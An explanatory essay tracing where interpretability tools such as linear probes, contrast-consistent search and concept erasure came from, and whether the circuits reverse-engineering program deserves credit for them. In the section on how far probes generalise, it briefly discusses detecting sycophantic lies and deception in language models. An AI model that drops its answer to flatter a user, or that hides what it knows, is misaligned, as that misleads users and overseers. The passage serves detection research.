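# Where interpretability tools came from, and which of them needed the reverse-engineering program

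## What the program is credited with, and how to judge a counterfactual origin

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind modern AI systems. A network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts automatically, so even the people who train a network usually cannot tell how it arrives at a given output. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this research, originally aimed to reverse-engineer networks by breaking them down into circuits. A circuit is a set of components, with the weights connecting them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. This reverse-engineering program began in 2020 with a series of articles titled Circuits.

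Researchers also often credit mechanistic interpretability with several working tools for inspecting and altering networks. These tools operate on activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled property, such as whether a sentence is true. Concept erasure changes activations so that a classifier can no longer recover a chosen concept from them. The logit lens converts a language model's intermediate activations into guesses about the next word. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour.

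None of these descriptions mentions a circuit. To judge reverse engineering by the tools' success, we need to know whether the tools came out of the attempt to find circuits, or whether other people built them, or would have built them, for their own reasons. If linear probes would exist anyway, a probe that works well is no evidence that reverse engineering is useful.

### How the credit is assigned

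Recent surveys credit the program with a wide range of methods. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse-engineer language models into understandable components. Its catalogue of methods includes probing, "vocabulary projection" (with the logit lens as the standard case), steering by vector arithmetic, activation patching (replacing an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run to see what it causes) and circuit discovery. By the survey's own descriptions, only circuit discovery aims to trace the pathways that implement a behaviour.

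*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, also treats probes as part of the field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) is more careful about the history. It notes that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability, that researchers in the new field adopted it, and that many people now classify it as a mechanistic method.

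Not everyone accepts the broad usage. In 2026 a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, explained to newcomers how the field's vocabulary had shifted. According to the post, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, "mech interp" once meant reverse-engineering a network's representations and mechanisms, and now means almost any technique that looks at weights or activations to understand, explain or predict behaviour. Its example of the newer meaning came from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which a research team said it had changed direction partly because it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse engineering.

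The post's author thought the change in meaning was reasonable. A commenter asked whether people really use the term for things like linear probes, which have nothing to do with mechanisms, and wrote that if so, "that seems perverse". The commenter wanted to keep "mechanistic" for studies of how a trained network computes something useful, and to call the rest just "interpretability". Another participant replied "Yep" and linked to the posters from that year's Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference.

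The exchange shows what many people in the field now mean by the words, but not where the tools came from, since researchers can adopt and rename tools they had no part in making.

### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Most of the tools make sense once one knows how a language model stores information while it runs. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model begins by looking up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token position to another, and feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position separately. What matters for the tools is how the layers combine. A layer does not replace the vector it receives; it computes an output and adds it on:

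new vector = old vector + output of the layer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. In large models it can have tens of thousands of entries.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Suppose the final vector is just (2, 1), and the columns for "Paris" and "Rome" are (3, 0) and (1, 2). "Paris" scores 2×3 + 1×0 = 6 and "Rome" scores 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, so the model rates "Paris" as more likely.

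Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which looks up a token's vector and multiplies it directly by the output matrix. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

The remaining idea is the direction, and its best-known illustration is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors that a neural language model had learned as a by-product of its training. They found that a relationship between words corresponds to a roughly constant offset between vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen", even though the model had not been explicitly taught about gender.

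Invented numbers show what is going on. Let each word have a vector of only two numbers:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 3) |
| woman | (2, 1) |
| king | (5, 4) |
| queen | (5.9, 2.2) |

King minus man plus woman is (5 − 1 + 2, 4 − 3 + 1) = (6, 2), and the nearest word is "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is (1, −2), and the step from "king" to "queen" is (0.9, −1.8), which is slightly shorter but points the same way. The line along (1, −2) represents gender, which neither number does by itself, and researchers call such a line a direction.

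This toy case shows three of the tools. Multiplying a word's first number by 1 and its second by −2, then adding the results, gives −5 for "man", −3 for "king", 0 for "woman" and 1.5 for "queen". A cut-off at −1.5 then separates the male words from the female ones, which is all a linear probe does. Adding (1, −2) to "man" gives "woman", which is steering. Removing every vector's component along (1, −2) puts "man" and "woman" at the same point, (2, 1), and "king" and "queen" at another, (5.6, 2.8). No classifier could then recover gender, so the concept is erased. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and the fit is never this exact, but the operations are the same in kind.

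The word2vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), introduced model architectures designed to make such vector arithmetic as accurate as possible. The regularity became one of the most familiar facts in research on language and machine learning.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from word vectors to whole networks. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, and the activation for a given input is roughly the sum of the vectors for the concepts present in that input.

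*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the sum as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept, and says that much interpretability work assumes the hypothesis without stating it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) counts both word offsets and linear probes as evidence for it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of hypotheses, which differ over when two representations count as the same. The hypothesis concerns what activations contain, not how the network computes them, so a person could believe it and build tools on it without ever having looked for a circuit.

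### What the program set out to do

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published in the online journal Distill on 10 March 2020, is the founding statement of the reverse-engineering program. The researchers worked at OpenAI and had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features, meaning properties of the input that a network detects, are the network's fundamental units and correspond to directions; that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

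Their work on curve detectors shows what they meant by understanding. Each of these neurons responds to curved lines at a particular angle. From the weights feeding into them, the researchers found that each neuron is excited by shorter curve segments of matching orientation at every point along the curve and inhibited by segments at opposing orientations. They then set weights by hand to implement the same rule, and the handmade version largely mimicked the original. They argued that a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

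*Zoom In* says that others had already suggested claims similar to its first (features as directions) and third (similarity across networks). It does not attribute the claim about circuits to anyone else. This matters for credit because a tool that needs only directions depends only on an idea that was already in circulation when the program began.

The name came from the same body of work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's decision. In December 2021, after several of the researchers had moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of the field, as the attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers". They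 compared this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They began with transformers that had at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, and said they were still very far from being able to do the same for large models.

In top-down representation work, the researcher picks a high-level concept and looks for it in whole activation vectors, without explaining the components that compute it. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) defined their approach as putting representations at the centre "rather than neurons or circuits". To find a direction for honesty, they gave a model prompts designed to bring out honest and dishonest behaviour, recorded the activations, and fitted a linear model to them. They also doubted that the circuits approach could fully succeed. Finding a circuit takes a great deal of manual work, and some networks keep functioning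 when researchers delete entire layers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a network is only a set of circuits.

Reviewers disagree about whether this kind of work belongs to mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) put probes and representation engineering under "concept-based" interpretability, which is top-down, and reserve "mechanistic" for the bottom-up study of components and connections. Sharkey and colleagues make nearly the same distinction but count both approaches as mechanistic. On their account, reverse engineering starts with components and looks for their roles, while concept-based work starts with roles and looks for the components that fill them. The distinction is also blurry in practice. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) points out that activation patching can be regarded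 as a very fine-grained case of representation engineering.

Whether the program deserves credit for a tool can depend on what "the program" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of "mechanistic", two concerning methods and two concerning communities. A researcher might, for example, enter the field through MATS, a training programme that they describe as a key point of entry for newcomers, and then build a steering method by subtracting one average activation from another. The method does not draw on circuits research, but its development may have depended heavily on the community that grew up around that research, which supplied colleagues, a forum and perhaps a salary. Evidence about the community cannot substitute for evidence about the research aim, so the two need separate answers for each tool.

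### Four tests

Nobody can rerun history without the Circuits articles. What one can do is to put the same questions to every tool and see how the answers fit together:

1. Did the tool exist before March 2020?
2. Does its derivation use any circuit-level result?
3. Did people outside the program reach it independently?
4. Did its builders work for the program, take its money or draw inspiration from it?

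The date is the easiest to check, but it doesn't give a sharp cutoff. According to the notes at the end of *Zoom In*, Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018 and presented the ideas in a keynote talk in 2019. A tool from 2019 could therefore owe something to the program before its first article appeared, but it is hard to see how one from 2016 could. Two tools should count as the same if they perform the same operation on the activations, whatever their inventors called it and whatever type of network they applied it to.

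One can test the derivation by listing what a person would need to know to build the tool, then checking whether any item is a finding about which components compute what. The toy probe above needed only word vectors and labels. Papers on steering and the logit lens constantly use the term "residual stream", which Elhage and colleagues made popular, but the term refers to a feature of the architecture: layers add their outputs together. Elhage and colleagues themselves trace this feature back to earlier network designs such as highway networks and LSTMs. A tool that relies on it therefore depends on how engineers built transformers, not on any discovery about circuits.

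Independent invention is the most direct evidence about what would have happened otherwise, because if two teams reach a method without contact, the method would still exist if one of them hadn't. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), which pointed to thousands of cases in which scientists working separately made similar discoveries. He took this to suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

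The data do not support Merton's stronger claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are in principle multiples. Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous coincidences show only that they can happen. Systematic attempts to count them mostly find low rates. A survey of 1,947 academics in 1966 implies that rivals anticipated about 2.5 percent of projects, and in structural biology between 1999 and 2017 the figure was 2.9 percent.

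Clancy calculates that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, an idea its discoverer drops has a 54 to 67 percent chance of remaining unpublished for the next twenty years. He stresses that the calculation treats all ideas alike, and that duplication is considerably more common for ideas that researchers know in advance to be important. Even so, the claim that a useful tool would have turned up anyway needs evidence of a second inventor, or at least a close precursor, for that particular tool.

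The inventions must also be independent, which is harder to establish than separate authorship. Merton himself explained multiple discovery by saying that scientists far apart respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". If two teams arrived at steering in the same year and both had read the 2013 work on word vectors, their agreement would show that anyone who knew that work could easily have found steering. It would also be good evidence that the method did not depend on circuits. But if both teams took the idea from the Circuits articles, the second team's result would not help us judge what would have happened without the program, because neither team would have had its starting point. Two inventions with one source are little more than one piece of evidence, and whether that evidence counts for or against the program depends on the source.

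This is why the builders' connections need checking too. Affiliations, acknowledgements and reference lists show who worked with whom and what they had read. Funding is another connection. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. These connections are only suggestive, because a funded researcher might have built the same tool on a different grant, and a researcher with no formal tie might have got the idea from a blog post and never cited it.

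### Four kinds of contribution

The program's counterfactual contribution to a tool is whatever the program added beyond what others would have produced without it. In the strongest case, nobody else would have built the tool. In a weaker case, somebody would have built it, but some years later. The program might also have made the tool more accurate, less computationally demanding or easier to interpret than it would otherwise have been. Or it might have affected only adoption, by bringing many more users to a method that already existed in good form.

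Arguments about credit often go wrong because one side is discussing whether the program brought a tool into existence and the other is discussing whether it got people to use it. A precursor from 2016 rules out the claims that the program created a tool in 2021 or made it arrive sooner, but the program may still have improved the tool or spread its use. If most people who use a method today learned it from mechanistic interpretability tutorials, that is evidence about adoption but not about who invented the method.

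Even critics credit the program with making interpretability more popular. Saphra and Wiegreffe document many complaints that the newer community reinvented methods language researchers already had, but they still hold it responsible for the field's "newfound popularity". It is hard to say how much of that popularity depended on the program, because the community grew at the same time as powerful language models such as GPT-3 emerged. Those models would have drawn more people into studying how they work internally even if no one had proposed to reverse-engineer them.

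## Linear probes, 2016 to 2022: classifiers trained on hidden layers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model carries information about tense. She collects several thousand sentences and labels each one 1 if it is in the past tense and 0 if it is not. She runs the model on every sentence and saves the activation vector, h, that the layer computes at the last token. Then she sets some of the vectors aside and fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no prediction, to the rest. The result is a linear probe:

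p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results and b, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b whose probabilities best match the labels, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

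If each activation had only two numbers, fitting might give w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. A sentence with activation (2, 1) would then score 1.5×2 − 1×1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which σ converts to a probability of 0.82, so the probe would classify it as past tense. A sentence with activation (0, 1) would score −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18, so the probe would classify it as not past tense.

Finally, the researcher tries the probe on the vectors she set aside. If it labels 95 percent of them correctly, and always guessing the more common label would be correct for only 60 percent, then the layer contains information about tense that a weighted sum can pick out. But she had to think of tense first, since probing, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, can find only concepts that somebody has already defined well enough to label.

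### Image networks and sentence vectors

The usual citation for linear probes is Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (October 2016), a paper on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio started from the fact that a network cannot add information about a picture as it passes the picture from layer to layer, so the last layer holds no more information than the first about whether the picture shows a lion. Yet the network makes its decision with a linear classifier on the last layer, and a linear classifier on raw pixels would do very badly. The layers must therefore be changing the form of the information, and Alain and Bengio wanted to measure how far this change had progressed at each layer.

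In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer to predict the picture's category, and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, the probe on the raw input was wrong 99 percent of the time. The error was 94 percent after the first block of layers and 31 percent after the last, and it fell at almost every block in between. This steady improvement surprised them because training directly scores only the final layer's output.

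They also used probes to find faults. They deliberately built a bad network of 128 layers, with a shortcut that let the signal bypass the first half. The network learned to classify handwritten digits, and its overall error did not indicate a problem, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half.

Language researchers had started probing slightly earlier. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Until then, researchers had mostly judged word vectors by whether they improved an application, and Köhn and Gupta's group wanted a more detailed evaluation.

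In August 2016, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik did the same for whole sentences. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* tested whether a sentence's vector preserves who did what to whom. In one test, a logistic regression classifier had to separate sentences in which a school does something from sentences in which something happens to a school. With sentence vectors made by averaging word vectors, which throws away word order, it was right about 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. With vectors from Skip-Thought, a network that takes word order into account, it was right 91 percent of the time.

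Ettinger and colleagues noted that their method resembled one from cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers decode patterns of human brain activation to study how people understand language. They did not say they had taken the idea from that field, but the comparison shows that neuroscientists were already applying the same reasoning to brains.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, published the same month, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested whether sentence vectors preserve a sentence's length, its words and their order. Their classifiers were closely related to linear probes, but were non-linear. They were at first puzzled that a classifier could predict length from averaged word vectors, which seem to have no place to store it. Its accuracy was 45 to 65 percent, against a baseline of 20 percent. This was possible because the more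 vectors one averages, the smaller in magnitude the average tends to be. The classifier used a real property of the vectors, but nobody had designed that property, and a later network might never use it.

In a well-designed probe experiment, Shi, Padhi and Knight (*Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, 2016) tested whether a neural translation system picks up grammar as a by-product of learning to translate. Older translation systems often had grammar built in, but the new neural systems did not. They trained a network to translate English into French, then took 10,000 separate English sentences and labelled each as active or passive. The network condensed each sentence into a vector of 1,000 numbers. They fitted a logistic regression to 9,000 of these vectors and tested it on the other 1,000. It was right 92.8 percent of the time, while always answering "active" would have scored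 82.8 percent because most of the sentences were active.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a network that had learned only to reproduce its English input. The probe scored 82.7 percent, no better than always giving the same answer. This comparison makes the original result much more convincing, because only the network's task had changed, not the sentences, labels or type of probe. They also looked for the individual units that carried each property, by repeatedly discarding those with the smallest probe weights. For voice, the ten best units did nearly as well as all 1,000. Attempts to locate a property in particular components therefore also predate the Circuits articles.

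Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) came closer still to the aims of reverse engineering. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, they trained networks to work out nested arithmetic expressions, such as one bracketed sum inside another. They hypothesized procedures that a network might be following, derived from each one what the activations should contain after every symbol, and trained "diagnostic classifiers" to test those predictions. They were trying to discover an algorithm inside a network, but they tested their hypotheses on the whole activation vector instead of tracing the algorithm through the weights, which the Circuits researchers later tried to do.

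### The probe's weights as a concept direction

The researchers discussed so far looked mainly at a probe's accuracy. The probe's fitted weights w also form a vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups of activations. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) treated that vector as the network's direction for a concept and called it a concept activation vector.

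To get a vector for "striped", a user gathers some pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through an image classifier, and fits a linear classifier that separates their activations. The next step goes beyond ordinary probing. For a given picture of a zebra, one can calculate how much the network's "zebra" score would rise or fall if its activation moved a tiny distance along the "striped" vector, v:

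sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra score) · v

The gradient gives how strongly the score responds to each entry of the activation. If the gradient is (0.5, 2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is their dot product, 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9, so a little more "striped" makes "zebra" more likely. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) computes the fraction of zebra pictures for which the sensitivity is positive.

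Even a randomly chosen set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the fitting, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded any concept whose scores did not differ consistently from one half. Among the concepts that passed, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. "Female" was highly relevant to the category "apron", although the network had never received gender labels. The method needs only a direction and a gradient, so it can be used without knowing how the layers compute stripes.

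### Memorisation and unused information

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model. With enough weights of its own, it can learn the task from its training labels and use the activations only to identify the word. Even when the activations do contain the information the probe is trained to detect, the model may never use it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the first problem. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tag 17 and "ran" tag 4. Since these tags follow no rule, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus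 accuracy on the control task, and measured it for probes on ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large non-linear probe learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe was much more selective, although it also memorised many of the random tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate (96.6 percent) than those on the first, but more selective (31.4).

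Other language researchers soon disputed the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argued that the control task is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has a single tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. The paper proposed comparing a probe's results on the activations with its results on an altered version of them. According to Belinkov, later work found the two approaches almost equivalent in theory and in practice. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed replacing accuracy with the length of the message needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that succeeds only by being complicated needs a longer message, so it scores worse.

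*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a more basic doubt, concluding that one cannot assume success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. The paper tested a method that probes a language model by giving it prompts, which reached 74 percent on the random tags. This made the method less selective than the alternatives by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but other tests pointed the opposite way. Researchers still use selectivity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), all 50 main probes beat control probes trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other on a scale where 1 is perfect.

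The random baseline is a problem even for linear probes. Alain and Bengio had already found that the layers of an untrained network could cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8 to 2 percent. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain that if a network mixes its inputs in enough random ways, some weighted sum of the results will approximate almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation, a linear probe on an untrained network recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

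They suggest also predicting in reverse, from the coordinates to the activations. In the trained network with the best result, the coordinates explained 99 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with about 20 percent in the untrained network. When Kutluozen and colleagues applied such tests to real image models, training had clearly produced more structure than chance would, but the properties they probed for were far from dominating the activations.

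None of these controls shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations. TCAV partly addresses this problem by measuring how the output responds to a direction in the model's activations. Amnesic probing, which grew out of concept erasure, removes the property from the activations and tests whether the model's predictions change.

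### Contrast-consistent search: a truth direction without labels

All of these probes need someone to supply the right answers, a serious limitation if the aim is to catch a model stating falsehoods that people cannot recognise. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

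Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's activation for each. The most obvious difference between the two is the final word, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A probe of the usual form then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. In place of labels, the fitting process minimises this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

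loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answered 0.5 to everything would make this term zero, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, it was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. They also tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrong answers before the questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the method's accuracy did not fall (it was 82.1 percent without the wrong answers and 83.8 percent with them).

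The main criticism is that the loss does not single out truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could track whether a question mentions an animal, setting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if it does, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. Its probabilities are always consistent and confident, so its loss is zero even though it has learned nothing about truth.

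The proof shows that such probes would count as ideal, but not that fitting would produce them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to 50 percent, and in many runs the probes separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly. In another, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict that opinion.

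The banana prompts are artificial, as Farquhar and colleagues admit, but Alice's case is worrying because a model's training text is full of people with opinions. A probe trained on correct labels would be unlikely to pick up either distraction, since a random word or a random opinion does not help predict the labels. The labels therefore seem to rule out distractions that logical consistency alone cannot.

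The consistency loss also may not contribute much. Farquhar and colleagues credit Emmons with pointing out that a standard statistical technique (finding the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most) achieved 97 to 98 percent of the method's performance in the original experiments. Most of that performance may therefore come from the paired texts. Later tests also found the method unreliable. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), it failed to reach good solutions on some datasets, and in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), it scored 63.0 percent on a test of common misconceptions, while a newer label-free method scored 90.9 percent.

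### How far probes generalise

If labels are available, a probe's practical value depends on whether it still works on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Early truth probes often did not. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to recognise true statements, and that Levinstein and Herrmann later found that such probes can fail on simple negated sentences. A probe that had learned truth itself should handle negation, so the ones that fail may have learned something that merely accompanies truth in their training data.

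The most informative recent study, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements) and tested each probe on the other kinds. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind, and the probes also transferred well between the five kinds. But they scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its answer to agree with the user.

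A single probe trained on all the data did well everywhere. Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions in the activations track truth in general, others track only one kind of truth, and a probe trained on a single kind tends to pick up a mixture. The model may not use the general direction, however, since pushing activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing along the narrower directions improved them.

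Their results also show that a very low score can be misleading. They built a dataset in which the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as a lie. A probe trained on this data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, far worse than guessing. The probe had plausibly learned factual truth in part, but with the labels reversed, in which case its low score would be a sign that the model did contain the information. This matters for deception probes, whose published scores vary widely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites scores between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes tested on deception that was not in their training data, but also an average of 0.376 across four models in a harder test. It notes that scores below chance tempt people to conclude that a model has learned to hide what it knows.

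Probes generalise better in some respects than in others. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes trained to recognise one kind of grammatical error usually worked on other kinds too, though their accuracy was about 7 to 14 percent higher on the kind they had been trained on. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes developed to monitor Google's models struggled with very long inputs and conversations of many turns. One reason, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests, is that the direction that separates factual from false answers at the start of a conversation may no longer do so later.

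### Applying the four tests

The reverse-engineering program could not have invented probing, because researchers were already training classifiers on word vectors in 2015 and on the inner layers of networks in 2016. That was two years before Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights and more than three years before the first Circuits article, in March 2020. TCAV and control tasks also came before that article. Contrast-consistent search came later, but it is a new way to fit an existing tool, the linear probe.

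Linear probes were derived without any reference to circuits. Building one requires activations, labels and logistic regression, which statisticians had used for decades. Contrast-consistent search replaces the labels with pairs of contradictory statements and the rule that their probabilities should sum to one.

There is also good evidence that the image and language versions were invented independently. Belinkov describes the two as concurrent, and Alain and Bengio cite none of the language studies. Alain and Bengio were thinking about how information changes form between layers, while the language researchers wanted a better way to evaluate vectors. By Clancy's figures, this kind of duplication is uncommon, which makes it more likely that the idea was easy to come up with for anyone with access to a network's activations.

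The people who built these probes had only slight connections to the reverse-engineering program. Alain and Bengio thank Canadian research funders, and Ettinger held a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. The only direct link to the program's founder, Olah, is in the TCAV paper, where Kim and colleagues thank him and two others for letting them use their image-generating code to check concept vectors visually. They credit the idea of training the classifiers to Alain and Bengio's paper and to work by Nicholas Carlini. Burns and colleagues feared that models will state falsehoods that human raters cannot detect. Many people in the mechanistic interpretability community share that fear, but people with no interest in circuits can have it too.

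The reverse-engineering program may still have improved probes or brought them into wider use. The main improvements before 2022 came from language researchers criticising their own method, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the probes in recent mechanistic work are open to many of the same criticisms. The case that the program widened their use is stronger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, covers Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as part of the field, so a newcomer today may well first learn about probes there.

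## Concept erasure, 2016 to 2023: from removing gender bias to LEACE

While language researchers were training probes to detect concepts in vectors, others tried to remove concepts from them to make software fairer. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word vectors trained on Google News articles. The vector arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The researchers feared that such vectors would influence real decisions. For example, a search engine that used them might rank John's web page above Mary's, even if both were computer science students and their pages were identical except for the names.

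Their remedy was to find a gender direction and subtract it. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", computed the difference within each pair, and found the single direction that best summarised the ten differences. If g is a vector of length 1 along this direction and w is the vector for a word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", then

new vector = w − (w · g) g

The dot product w · g measures how far the word lies along the gender direction, and the formula subtracts that much. A second step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender.

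*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the bias survived this treatment. Subtracting one direction barely changes most distances between words, so "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and had an algorithm sort their corrected vectors into two clusters, without giving it any information about gender. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the correction. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.88 percent accuracy. They concluded that the gender direction is a good way to measure a word's bias but is not the only place the bias is found.

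### Iterative nullspace projection

The obvious response was to find the directions with an algorithm. Researchers already had one data-driven method, adversarial training, which trains a network for its main task while penalising it whenever a second network can recover the concept. But this method requires retraining the model, and newly trained classifiers could often still recover the concept afterwards.

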